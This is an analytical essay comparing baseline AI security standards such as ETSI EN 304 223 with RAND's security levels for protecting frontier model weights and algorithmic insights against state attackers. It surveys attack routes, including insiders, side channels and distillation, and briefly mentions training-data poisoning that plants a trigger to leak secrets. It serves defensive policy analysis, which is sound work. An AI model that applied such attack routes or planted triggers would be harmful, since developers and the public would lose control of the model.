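# Baseline AI Security Standards and State-Level Threats to Frontier Models

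## What attackers want from a frontier developer, and how attackers are graded

AI security standards list the minimum measures an organisation should take to protect an AI system from attack. One European example is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), published by ETSI, a standards body that began in telecommunications and now also covers AI. The standard applies to any business or individual, in any sector, that creates or adapts an AI model. Under this text, OpenAI and a hospital that adapts a chatbot for its patients both count as "Developers".

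A few of those developers are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. They hold files and know-how that foreign intelligence services have good reason to want. EN 304 223 has thirteen principles, each with its own list of provisions, but only one provision names the most valuable of those files, the model weights. It requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where the weights could be confidential. How much such a standard helps against a state that sets out to steal depends first on what the state would take and how capable it is.

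### Weights and algorithmic insights

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The research organisation RAND focused on the weights in its study of AI theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), because they are the product of everything costly that goes into a model: computing power, training data and improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

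A thief who copies the file avoids all of that expense and needs only hardware to run the model and the model's architecture (the layout that exists before training starts). RAND put the cost of running the model below half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words of text). Architecture is harder to keep secret than weights, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the stolen file. The thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring and train it further for other purposes. The prices are from 2024 and the models are old, but the argument depends on the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one.

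Weights run to terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing or blocking a copy on its way out. Most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, and RAND argued that a company can therefore put it behind interfaces that resist copying. A rival can still reproduce some of the model's capabilities without the file through distillation, which is training its own model on the original model's outputs.

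The other target is know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to algorithmic insights, which it defines as new techniques, methods or design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Some, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, concern how a model is trained. Others are used after the main training. The best known of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer further training. A third group makes a finished model run better or at lower cost. The definition leaves out the weights themselves, raw data, and anything already public.

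Such knowledge is valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Frontier developers were also increasing the computing power they used for training about fivefold a year, so effective computing power grew about fifteenfold annually. A country short of advanced chips can make up some of the shortage by inventing or stealing better methods.

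Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks while reportedly using a tenth of the computing power and budget, or less. But DeepSeek's often-quoted figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run of one model, not the research before it, and analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Still, the example shows why a state would want the methods, although it is not a case of theft.

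Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight provides no model but can be applied to every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who had obtained the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it could have made every generation of language models they trained much more usable. A thief needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use an insight, but one who lacks these could sell it to someone who has them. The advantage may last only weeks, until someone else has the same idea, or it may last years.

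Insights are also hard to guard. An insight may be short, and it may exist in code, in an internal document and in several people's heads at once. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 report thought that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call. For this reason, RAND has created separate insight security levels.

### Theft, sabotage and open release

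Security specialists distinguish between a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Theft breaches confidentiality because someone reads or copies what they should not have. Sabotage damages integrity by corrupting a model, or availability by putting it out of service. Data poisoning is a form of sabotage in which an attacker slips malicious material into the training data to damage a model's performance or behaviour.

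Both RAND studies deal almost entirely with theft. ETSI EN 304 223 also covers sabotage at some length. For instance, it requires developers to document where their public training data came from, because poisoned data is usually discovered only after training, if at all. The standard could therefore turn out to be weak against states stealing weights and still be useful for most of what it covers. Theft and sabotage also overlap somewhat in practice, since an attacker might poison training data so that the finished model reveals secrets in response to a trigger.

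Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, there is no value in guarding particular copies, as RAND notes. The developer may still have training techniques worth stealing, because the weights reveal only some of the methods used to produce them.

### Five grades of attacker

"State-level threat" is a vague phrase. RAND's scale of operational capacity is the most usable attempt to define it, and grades operations from OC1 to OC5 by the people, time and money behind them. The figures given for each grade are rough upper limits.

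| Grade | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attempts |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers on opportunistic work |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
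| OC4 | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The grades differ in state support as well as in money and headcount. An OC4 attacker has state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, and an OC5 attacker can draw on infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND pairs each grade with the security level of the same number, SL1 to SL5, which is meant to stop attackers of that grade.

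OC3 is an odd mixture of insiders and criminal syndicates. A senior researcher with a grudge has almost no budget but doesn't need one, because the company has already given that person access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the two groups together because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures differ. But an insider whom a foreign service has bribed, blackmailed or planted has a state's resources behind them, and under RAND's definitions belongs to an OC4 or OC5 operation.

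RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, a figure that is missing from the table but matters more than any number in it. If that is anywhere near right, a frontier developer need only be among a state's top hundred priorities to face a hundred professionals for a year. A hundred such operations at full budget would cost $1 billion, the same as a single operation at the ceiling of OC5, and the true cost is probably lower because states reuse tools and infrastructure.

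RAND gives the estimate as part of a definition, without a count to support it. It does cite a 2013 *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, which is consistent with the estimate, but a count of operations doesn't measure their size. The 2024 study is based on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much more closely about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5, so the scale is least certain for state attackers. RAND suspects that it underestimates them, because many of the national security experts it consulted said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. I would treat the budgets and the figure of 100 as order-of-magnitude estimates.

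### What a standard consists of, and when it binds

The basic unit of a security standard is the control, a single measure such as limiting who can read a file. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a catalogue of hundreds of controls, Special Publication 800-53, according to Lubell, who developed a software tool for working with it. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* offers three ready-made sets of controls, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

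An organisation can then use an overlay to adapt a selection of controls to a particular technology or community. Under NIST's glossary entry *overlay*, an overlay can be stricter or looser than the baseline it modifies. NIST is preparing overlays for AI in a project called *Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (formerly *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*), and the project's list of components to cover includes model weights.

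*Writing World Class Standards*, ETSI's drafting guide, reserves "shall" for mandatory requirements and "should" for recommendations, which users of a standard are expected to follow unless they have a strong reason not to. Under EN 304 223, developers *shall* keep an inventory of their assets and separate their development environments from other environments, and they *should* use independent security testers.

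The provision on weights is mandatory (a "shall"), but what it requires is "proportionate protections". ETSI's own guide says every requirement should be testable, with a clear and obvious way of showing compliance. But a company with a few access rules and a company with a guarded, isolated data centre could both argue that they provide proportionate protections. Still, it is hard to see what else a single sentence could require of both the hospital and the frontier developer.

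A conformity assessment tests whether an organisation meets a standard's requirements, and either the organisation itself or an outsider may carry it out. ETSI has a companion document for this purpose, TS 104 216. An assessment can be no more exact than the requirement it tests, so a company can pass by satisfying the assessor that its protections are proportionate, without showing that they would stop an OC4 attacker.

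None of this is compulsory yet. "Shall" binds only those who choose to claim that they meet the standard. EU law defines a standard, whether European or national, as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 as their own and withdraw anything that conflicted with it. Adoption gave it a national label in each country but did not require any company to follow it.

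A voluntary standard becomes binding when something with legal force, such as a contract, requires compliance. If a customer writes the standard into a contract, a supplier who ignores it is in breach. Governments and big companies can do the same on a larger scale by buying only from suppliers who comply. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, promotes EN 304 223 partly as a common baseline to cite in supplier requirements and procurement.

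Law is the stronger route. Regulators may use a standard to define who can enter a market, and the EU has a formal procedure for this. Legislation states an essential requirement in general terms, the European Commission asks a standards body to fill in the technical detail, and companies can then use the resulting "harmonised standard" to claim compliance. ETSI has produced many of these for radio equipment. The foreword to EN 304 223 does not mention such a request from the Commission.

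### Five views

People who accept this picture of the threat can still disagree about what to do. Supporters of a common baseline, including ETSI, want one set of protections across the whole AI supply chain. Supporters of separate security levels think the few companies facing state attackers need much stronger protection, such as the purpose-built facilities in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which are meant to withstand the most advanced of those attackers. Supporters of compulsory rules argue that companies will not voluntarily invest enough in security, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public. Others would rely on intelligence agencies, arguing that only a state has the knowledge and powers to defend against another state. Sceptics doubt that security against states is worth the money and the slower research, or that a company could achieve it at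 all.

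## The case for one baseline standard for everyone

The argument for a common baseline starts with ordinary organisations rather than frontier developers. While preparing its first rules on AI security, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a survey of 350 businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it. Nearly half (47%) had no security practices specific to AI, and another 13% were unsure whether they had any. Asked whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39% of the businesses said no and 33% didn't know. DSIT published the results in May 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*.

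Local councils had similar trouble. The Local Government Association reported in its *Call for views on the cyber security of AI* that 81% of respondents to its own survey considered cyber security the greatest risk of AI. Councils also named the lack of standards as a barrier to using AI. Organisations like these are unlikely to write a good list of protections on their own, and a free one from a recognised body would help them a great deal.

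The reason for having a single list came from a second piece of DSIT's research, a risk assessment that found weaknesses at every stage of an AI system's life and broadly similar threats across AI technologies. If a hospital's chatbot and a frontier model fail in similar ways, the same measures should help both. But the assessment compared kinds of weakness rather than kinds of attacker, and only a few of its 22 examples of attacks on AI came from real incidents, so it offered little evidence about who attacks AI companies or how hard they try.

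### From guidelines to a European standard

EN 304 223 began as British guidance. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. DSIT turned the guidelines into a draft code of practice with 12 principles and consulted on it from 15 May to 9 August 2024. It planned to publish a voluntary British code and then base a global standard on it.

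DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, with 80% of those who answered the question supporting the plan. Between 83% and 90% supported each principle. DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models, and published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January. It then took the code to ETSI because industry has a large role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast.

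The British code became a European standard in just over ten months. ETSI issued the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and ETSI (2025) counted 72 "trackable principles" under the 13 main ones. The procedure for turning it into a European Standard ran from 8 September to 8 December, the day of adoption. National standards organisations approved the text by vote, according to TelecomTV's *ETSI releases world-leading standard for securing AI*. The provisions that matter for theft came through almost word for word, so the British consultation settled most of what the European standard requires on the subject.

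The standard still lacks a formal role under the EU's AI Act. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for it, noted in *AI Security Standards* (2025) that the Commission had not invited ETSI to respond to its request for standards under the Act. ETSI has mapped its work to the Act anyway, and Cadzow reported that TS 104 223 and related documents match most of the Act's requirements.

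### Principles, phases and roles

EN 304 223 arranges its principles by the stages of an AI system's life.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats. 2. Design for security as well as function and performance. 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility. |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. |
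| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities. |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour. |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly. |

Each provision states who is responsible for it. Developers create or adapt a model. System Operators deploy it in their own infrastructure and maintain it. Data Custodians control who may use the data and maintain its integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and Affected Entities are people and technologies that the system affects less directly. One company can hold several roles. A frontier developer that trains a model and serves it to customers from its own data centres is both a Developer and a System Operator, so it must follow the provisions for both.

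Two companion documents add detail. TR 104 128 is a guide with worked examples that grew out of a British implementation guide, which DSIT commissioned mainly for small and medium-sized companies. TS 104 216 explains how to assess whether a system conforms. ETSI lists both as informative references, meaning they may be useful but are "not required for conformance", so a company can claim to meet the standard without following any of the guide's recommendations.

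### The provisions that bear on theft

The May 2024 draft had no provision on model weights. DSIT added one after the consultation, to recognise that training data and weights might be confidential, and it is now provision 5.2.1-4.2 of the European standard. Provision 5.2.1-4 is firmer. It requires developers to protect sensitive data, "such as training or test data", against unauthorised access, and doesn't mention proportionality. A strict assessor could argue that weights are sensitive data too, but that argument is harder to win because the drafters gave weights their own provision with softer wording.

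The consultation loosened the requirement on access control. DSIT's draft required developers to "adopt appropriate access controls" for their models and data. Provision 5.2.2-1 now requires them to evaluate their access control frameworks and "identify appropriate measures". Read literally, this wording could let a company identify a measure and never install it. Another provision narrows this gap by requiring developers to have processes and tools to track, authenticate and secure their assets, but an assessor would still have found the draft wording easier to enforce.

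The most concrete protection is in provision 5.2.2-3, which requires developers to set up dedicated environments for developing and tuning models. Technical controls must keep those environments separate and enforce least privilege (each person or program gets only the access its task needs). This would make some thefts harder, because an intruder who got into the company's email system would not automatically reach the machines that hold the model. However, the provision's stated purpose is to protect training data. Non-public training data may be present only in the training and development environments, but there is no similar rule for weights.

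The draft also went a little further here, requiring a segregated environment for research and for production models. The final version mentions development and tuning but not research, and the standard has no other provision specifically on protecting research know-how. A company could list its algorithmic insights as assets in its inventory, but the standard does not suggest doing so.

Many developers sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Provision 5.2.2-2 requires developers to apply controls against attacks through the API, and gives the example of limiting how fast a customer can query the model. Rate limits are relevant to theft by distillation, because a rival needs a great many of the model's outputs to train its own model on them. Provision 5.2.5-4 recommends that developers also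 check whether outputs would let users reverse engineer parts of the model that aren't public.

Threat modelling, the exercise in which a company works out how someone might attack its system, comes under 5.1.3-1. Developers and System Operators must analyse threats and manage risks, and their threat modelling should address AI-specific attacks. The provision names three:

- data poisoning
- model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs
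- membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data

The list is not exhaustive, but a team that considered only its three examples would miss the risk of someone copying the weights. One of the attacks corrupts a model, and the other two expose its training data.

Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires System Operators to choose controls for these risks based on several considerations, including cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". This was only a recommendation in the draft. By making it mandatory, DSIT strengthened the duty to act but also wrote the company's own risk tolerance into a binding requirement. That is sensible for most System Operators, since a retailer with a customer-service chatbot should not spend more on protecting it than a breach would cost. But a frontier developer whose board was comfortable with the risk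 could use the same wording to justify stopping well short of what defending against a state attacker would require.

### The price of agreement

Supporters of the baseline can fairly argue that stricter wording might have produced no standard at all. Of the 65 organisations that answered DSIT's question on cost, 62% expected the requirements to have financial or other effects on them, although very few gave figures. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, objected that a code of practice should by definition contain principles or recommendations, not prescriptive requirements. Others, however, asked the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately.

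The drafters had to find wording that most of these groups could accept, and they made concessions in both directions. Apart from the provision on weights, they added a firm requirement for developers to publish cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints that let a customer check that a model component is genuine). They dropped a recommendation that developers carry out red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. Some respondents had called the testing provisions too prescriptive and pointed out that no international framework for red teaming existed.

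DSIT sometimes overstated the agreement it found. It wrote that a majority considered the existing detail sufficient, and gave this as one reason for not adding more detailed provisions. Only 45% of 107 responses took that view, with 32% against and 23% unsure. The most common request throughout the consultation was for more detail, which DSIT provided mostly in the optional guide.

Still, affordability matters because the standard covers so many kinds of organisation. A mandatory rule that made sense for a company guarding weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars would be absurd for a council that has tuned a chatbot on its waste collection timetable. If the standard included that rule, the council would ignore the whole standard, including the provisions on access control, patches and suppliers that it needed.

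### How far "proportionate" can stretch

The best answer to the charge that a baseline standard is too weak is that a proportionate rule requires more as the risk grows. A frontier developer that follows EN 304 223 in good faith must list its assets, and the weights of its best model will be near the top. It must analyse the threats to its systems, and anyone who has read RAND's work or news coverage will conclude that foreign intelligence services want those weights. It must then put proportionate protections in place, and a few access rules can't be proportionate to an adversary with a hundred professionals and a year to work. On this reading, the standard already requires far more of OpenAI than of a hospital, without a separate text for either.

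Proportionality also keeps the standard current, because a duty to match protection to threat becomes more demanding as attackers improve. A list of specific measures from 2023 would look dated today. DSIT removed fixed time periods and some technical detail from the draft partly for this reason.

This answers the criticism that a baseline holds strong companies back, since nothing in EN 304 223 prevents a developer from doing more. It is less clear whether the standard obliges a developer to do more, because that depends on the threat analysis, which DSIT weakened after the consultation. The draft would have required each developer to document "adversarial motivations" and the corresponding attack routes, but DSIT moved this into the guide to keep the code from being too prescriptive. A frontier developer that had to write down who might want its weights, and why, could hardly have left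 out foreign states, and an assessor could have compared the list with the company's defences. Under the final text, a company can analyse data poisoning competently and leave out espionage.

EN 304 223 also doesn't specify what the protections should be proportionate to. A developer could measure them against the commercial value of the weights, the harm to the public if someone stole them, or the skill of the likely thief, and would arrive at very different levels of protection. A model that could help with cyberattacks might bring its developer modest revenue and still be worth an expensive operation to a foreign intelligence service.

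An assessor who knew the field could resolve all of this sensibly and refuse to pass a frontier developer with ordinary corporate security. Proportionality works well when someone with expertise and authority decides what is proportionate. Under EN 304 223, the company makes that decision first, and because the standard is voluntary, nobody else can overrule the company.

### Which attackers the drafters had in mind

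The drafters explained their reasons at length but never identified the class of attacker they wanted to stop. DSIT's consultation document refers only to "malicious actors". In its slides on why it wanted a standard, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the NCSC said it was seeking international agreement on "minimum security requirements". It expected the AI industry to support the standard because the requirements were reasonable and proportionate. ETSI (2026) announced the finished text as protection against "growing and increasingly sophisticated cyber threats", which could describe almost any attacker.

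Cadzow said that when ETSI began its work on AI security, people did not even agree on what counted as an attack on AI. There were plenty of scare stories from film and fiction, and he cited Skynet and HAL 9000. Part of the committee's job was to replace these with a sober account that both experts and outsiders could follow. That work was worthwhile, but it is very different from designing defences against a foreign intelligence service.

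The drafters said nothing about attackers, though they had frontier developers in mind. DSIT stated that its code and the planned standard covered all AI technologies, including frontier AI. It also asked respondents whether it had missed any risks, "such as those linked to Frontier AI", and 46% of the 99 who answered thought it had. DSIT replied that its risk assessment had already captured many of these and that quite a few others fell outside the scope of the work.

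The drafters were probably thinking about the attackers most organisations meet, and included frontier developers because basic security is good for them too. Nothing in the published record compares EN 304 223 with any grade on RAND's scale. No one involved claimed that the standard would stop OC5 operations, so it would be unfair to fault it for not doing so, and a frontier developer would be equally wrong to cite compliance as evidence that it can stop them.

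### The American overlays and the ISO standards

NIST's overlays could in principle be more exact than the European standard, but they are much further from completion. NIST (2026), an outline for a January workshop, lists five planned volumes: an overview and overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. NIST intended to release drafts of the overview and the predictive AI overlay by the fiscal quarter that ended in June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

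As of 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. The most recent change was to the name, formerly COSAiS, after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The planned overlay for predictive AI now appears under the heading of predictive "SI". Its two example systems schedule machine repairs and screen job applicants.

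The January outline assumes that a breach of the AI system would do moderate damage and that the organisation already has NIST's moderate-impact controls in place. This is reasonable for repair schedules and job applications, but the assumption matters a great deal for theft. It is in a section that NIST intends for the overview volume, next to statements about "the overlays in this series", so as drafted it appears to cover the later overlays too, including the one for AI developers.

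The moderate-impact assumption would be a strange starting point for a company whose weights a foreign state wants to steal, but it is not final. NIST asked reviewers specifically about it and promised in a footnote to revisit it. An overlay can also add controls above its baseline. One of the controls the outline adds, "Prevent Exfiltration", covers stopping information from leaving a system and is not in the moderate set.

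Even that control reflects the example the drafters were working from. The outline applies it to deployment and maintenance, on the assumption that exfiltration may do less damage during development and training. A thief would gain very little from a half-trained repair scheduler, but a frontier developer's weights are worth stealing as soon as training has produced them, often months before the model reaches customers. NIST has not yet published a draft of the overlay for developers, which will need a different assumption.

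Many companies already hold certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. It requires an organisation to continually assess its risks, select controls, check that they work and correct them. The organisation decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and how much risk it will accept, so the standard depends on proportionality as heavily as EN 304 223 does. ETSI lists ISO/IEC 27001 as a reference for the principle on threats and risks but does not require developers to meet it. The newer ISO/IEC 27090 deals specifically with security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in 2025 and offers guidance, not requirements that an auditor could certify.

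### A floor for stricter rules

Defenders of the baseline argue that stricter rules grow out of softer ones, and a UK precedent supports them. In 2018 the UK published a voluntary code for the security of internet-connected consumer products such as cameras and smart speakers. Parliament later built on it in the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which DSIT calls the world's first enforceable security requirements for consumer technology. techUK cited the same precedent in its consultation response and attributed the move to legislation to poor adherence to the code. Both accounts suggest that a voluntary text can give legislators something to enforce if they decide that a voluntary approach is not enough.

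The British government has not presented the AI code as sufficient for frontier developers. In the foreword to DSIT's response, the minister, Peter Kyle, promised binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". DSIT also expects AI companies to follow its codes on software and cyber governance, and describes the set of codes as moving from general to more specific advice as risks increase. Stricter requirements for frontier developers would fit easily on top of these codes.

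Stricter rules for frontier developers also need definitions, which take time to write. Their drafters have to settle what counts as a developer, an AI system or data poisoning, and who is responsible when one company trains a model and another runs it. EN 304 223 already has answers that national standards bodies across Europe have voted for. A regulator could adopt those answers and spend its effort on the harder question of how strongly to protect model weights.

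The baseline may help frontier developers most by making their suppliers more secure. A developer buys software, data and computing power from other companies, many of them small, and a state that can't get into the developer directly may try a supplier instead. Under provision 5.1.2-7 of ETSI's standard, a developer must carry out due diligence on any external provider and should make sure that the provider follows the standard too. Another provision recommends that contracts with cloud companies support the standard's infrastructure requirements. If frontier developers wrote these terms into all their contracts, hundreds of firms that have never thought about AI security would have to consider it. This would close some of the easiest routes into a developer, though it wouldn't stop a determined intelligence service.

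## The case for separate security levels for frontier developers

Under EN 304 223, a frontier developer decides for itself which protections are proportionate. Supporters of separate security levels would instead specify a grade of attacker, work out which measures could stop it, and ask the developer to adopt them. Outsiders could then check a company's claim to have reached a given level.

In recent years, general security frameworks have moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND considered this reasonable when the organisation itself bears the consequences of its mistakes, but saw a problem when a theft could harm people outside the company. RAND also warned that a fixed list of requirements could distract a security team from the particular weaknesses of its own systems.

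AI companies had also created a practical need for levels. Several had published policies promising stronger security as their models became more dangerous, often defining each step by the attackers the company should be able to keep out. As of 2024, RAND found no concrete plans for the security measures in these policies, and it offered its five levels as a rough blueprint.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal the weights

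RAND began by listing 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials such as passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance through a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The other four are tapping networks or reading the signals that equipment gives off, getting physical access to machines, corrupting suppliers, and bribing, extorting or planting employees. The list extends to armed break-ins and military takeover, but some of the hardware is cheap. Anyone can buy a USB cable for $180 that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

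Most of the attack vectors have documented real-world uses. RAND also included some that experts considered new but likely, and a few that readers cannot verify because they rest on several experts' accounts of state attacks that never became public.

Experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. The score represents the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only SL1 security. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. Because the scores describe single operations, they understate the danger from a state that keeps trying. A method with a 10% chance of success per attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

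RAND based the levels largely on the scores, placing each countermeasure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack in question. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals and disgruntled employees has no reason to defend against those eight. This is the best evidence in the report for treating state attackers separately, because strengthening defenses against less capable attackers would still leave some routes open.

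The scores summarise expert opinion, not direct measurements. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND reported a "center of mass" of their views rather than a true average, and it discarded opinions that known cases contradicted. Experts disagreed especially widely about side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a machine's timing, power use or emissions, and about whether states hold large stocks of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Both issues matter mainly for SL4 and SL5.

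### What each level requires

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for several independent layers of security, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others.

| Level | Meant to stop | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, regular updates, access logs | None specified |
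| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Central weight storage, copy-resistant interfaces, an insider threat programme | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Isolated weight storage, confidential computing, hardware limits on output | Four |
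| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formally verified hardware | Eight |

SL3 is the first level whose threat model includes insiders. The developer keeps its weights on dedicated devices and requires more than one person to approve sensitive operations. It checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. It also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, gives the team its design documents and code, and has them test what an employee could do.

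At SL4, the developer protects critical points with specialised hardware instead of relying on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware. Guards keep phones and other devices away from the machines that hold the weights. The security team must have dealt with intelligence agencies before and be able to find zero-days itself. RAND also wants the developer to vet its investors and occasionally test its employees' integrity.

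SL5 changes how the whole company works. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. The company cannot recover a lost encryption key, because a recovery system would give a thief another way in. It writes its own software and builds its own hardware, or gets them from an extremely reliable source. The model takes a constant time to answer, so that nobody can learn anything from its delays. Engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a serious fault that has stopped production.

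RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since worked out one level in far more detail. It proposes 262 controls, adapted from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, to protect against 31 attack vectors. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step over six to 12 months. Checking a company against this list is much easier for an assessor than deciding whether its protections are "proportionate". But SL3 is meant to protect against organised crime and insiders, so a company that implemented every control would still be one level short of what RAND recommends against an ordinary state operation.

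### How much RAND claims for the levels

RAND describes its 2024 benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They list the measures experts would expect at each level, and a developer might reach the same security with other measures. RAND generally advises companies to implement one level well before investing heavily in the next, because costs rise steeply. But a company that needs several levels within a few years may have to start early on the measures that take longest.

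RAND also defines the security levels cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the class of attackers specified for its level, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

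The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If either group is right, much of the money a company spends on SL5 would be wasted. RAND's levels reflect a middle position, that defenses beyond SL3 are needed and can seriously hinder even an OC5 operation. I find that position reasonable, since states have limited time and people, but no public test has settled the argument.

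### Fewer copies, fewer people

Many of the measures aim to reduce the number of places and people a thief could use to reach the weights. The developer first has to know where every copy is, because one forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine can make the rest of the security pointless. RAND therefore recommends monitoring copies at SL2 and storing them centrally at SL3.

One of the sharpest disagreements among RAND's experts was over how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that a company could not secure its weights without cutting that number to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

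Through a hardened interface, researchers can run or fine-tune the model and get the results, but can't download the weights. This lets far more people work with the model than could safely be given the weights. The interface's code should offer only simple operations and use very little outside software, so that reviewers can examine all of it.

Insider programmes address the risk from people who still have access to the weights. The company monitors how staff interact with the weights, tells them it is doing so, and gives them a way to report colleagues or approaches that worry them. The same measures help against outsiders, because a hacker who has taken over an employee's account looks like an insider to the company's systems.

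If the machines that hold the weights have no connection to the internet, a foreign intelligence service cannot attack them remotely. It has to corrupt a supplier, recruit an employee, enter the building or find a way to carry data across the air gap. States have done all of these things to well-protected targets, but each takes longer than an attack over the internet and carries a greater risk of discovery.

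### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Encryption protects model weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure. Irregular, an AI security company, explains that the model runs in a secure enclave, a part of the hardware isolated from the rest of the machine, its operating system, and the cloud company's administrators.

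Before the enclave receives the key to the weights, it has to send cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it is running, a step called attestation. If the proof doesn't match what the developer approved, the weights stay encrypted, and an administrator with complete control of the server would see only scrambled data.

The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Commercial products have since advanced. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that the company's Blackwell chips can run a model with confidential computing across as many as eight chips at up to 98% of normal speed. These are the vendor's own figures, and they don't measure resistance to attack.

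A new open standard extends the idea to weights that a developer sends to a customer's data centre. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, from a company called OPAQUE, which releases the key only to hardware that meets conditions the developer has signed. Its public test suite has 91 checks, all of which use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the graphics chip. A more serious limit is that a signature can be valid even if an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware, and researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips. Confidential computing is therefore strongest against remote intruders and dishonest administrators, and a developer that fears a state still needs guards to keep people away from the chips.

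### How long a capped channel delays a thief

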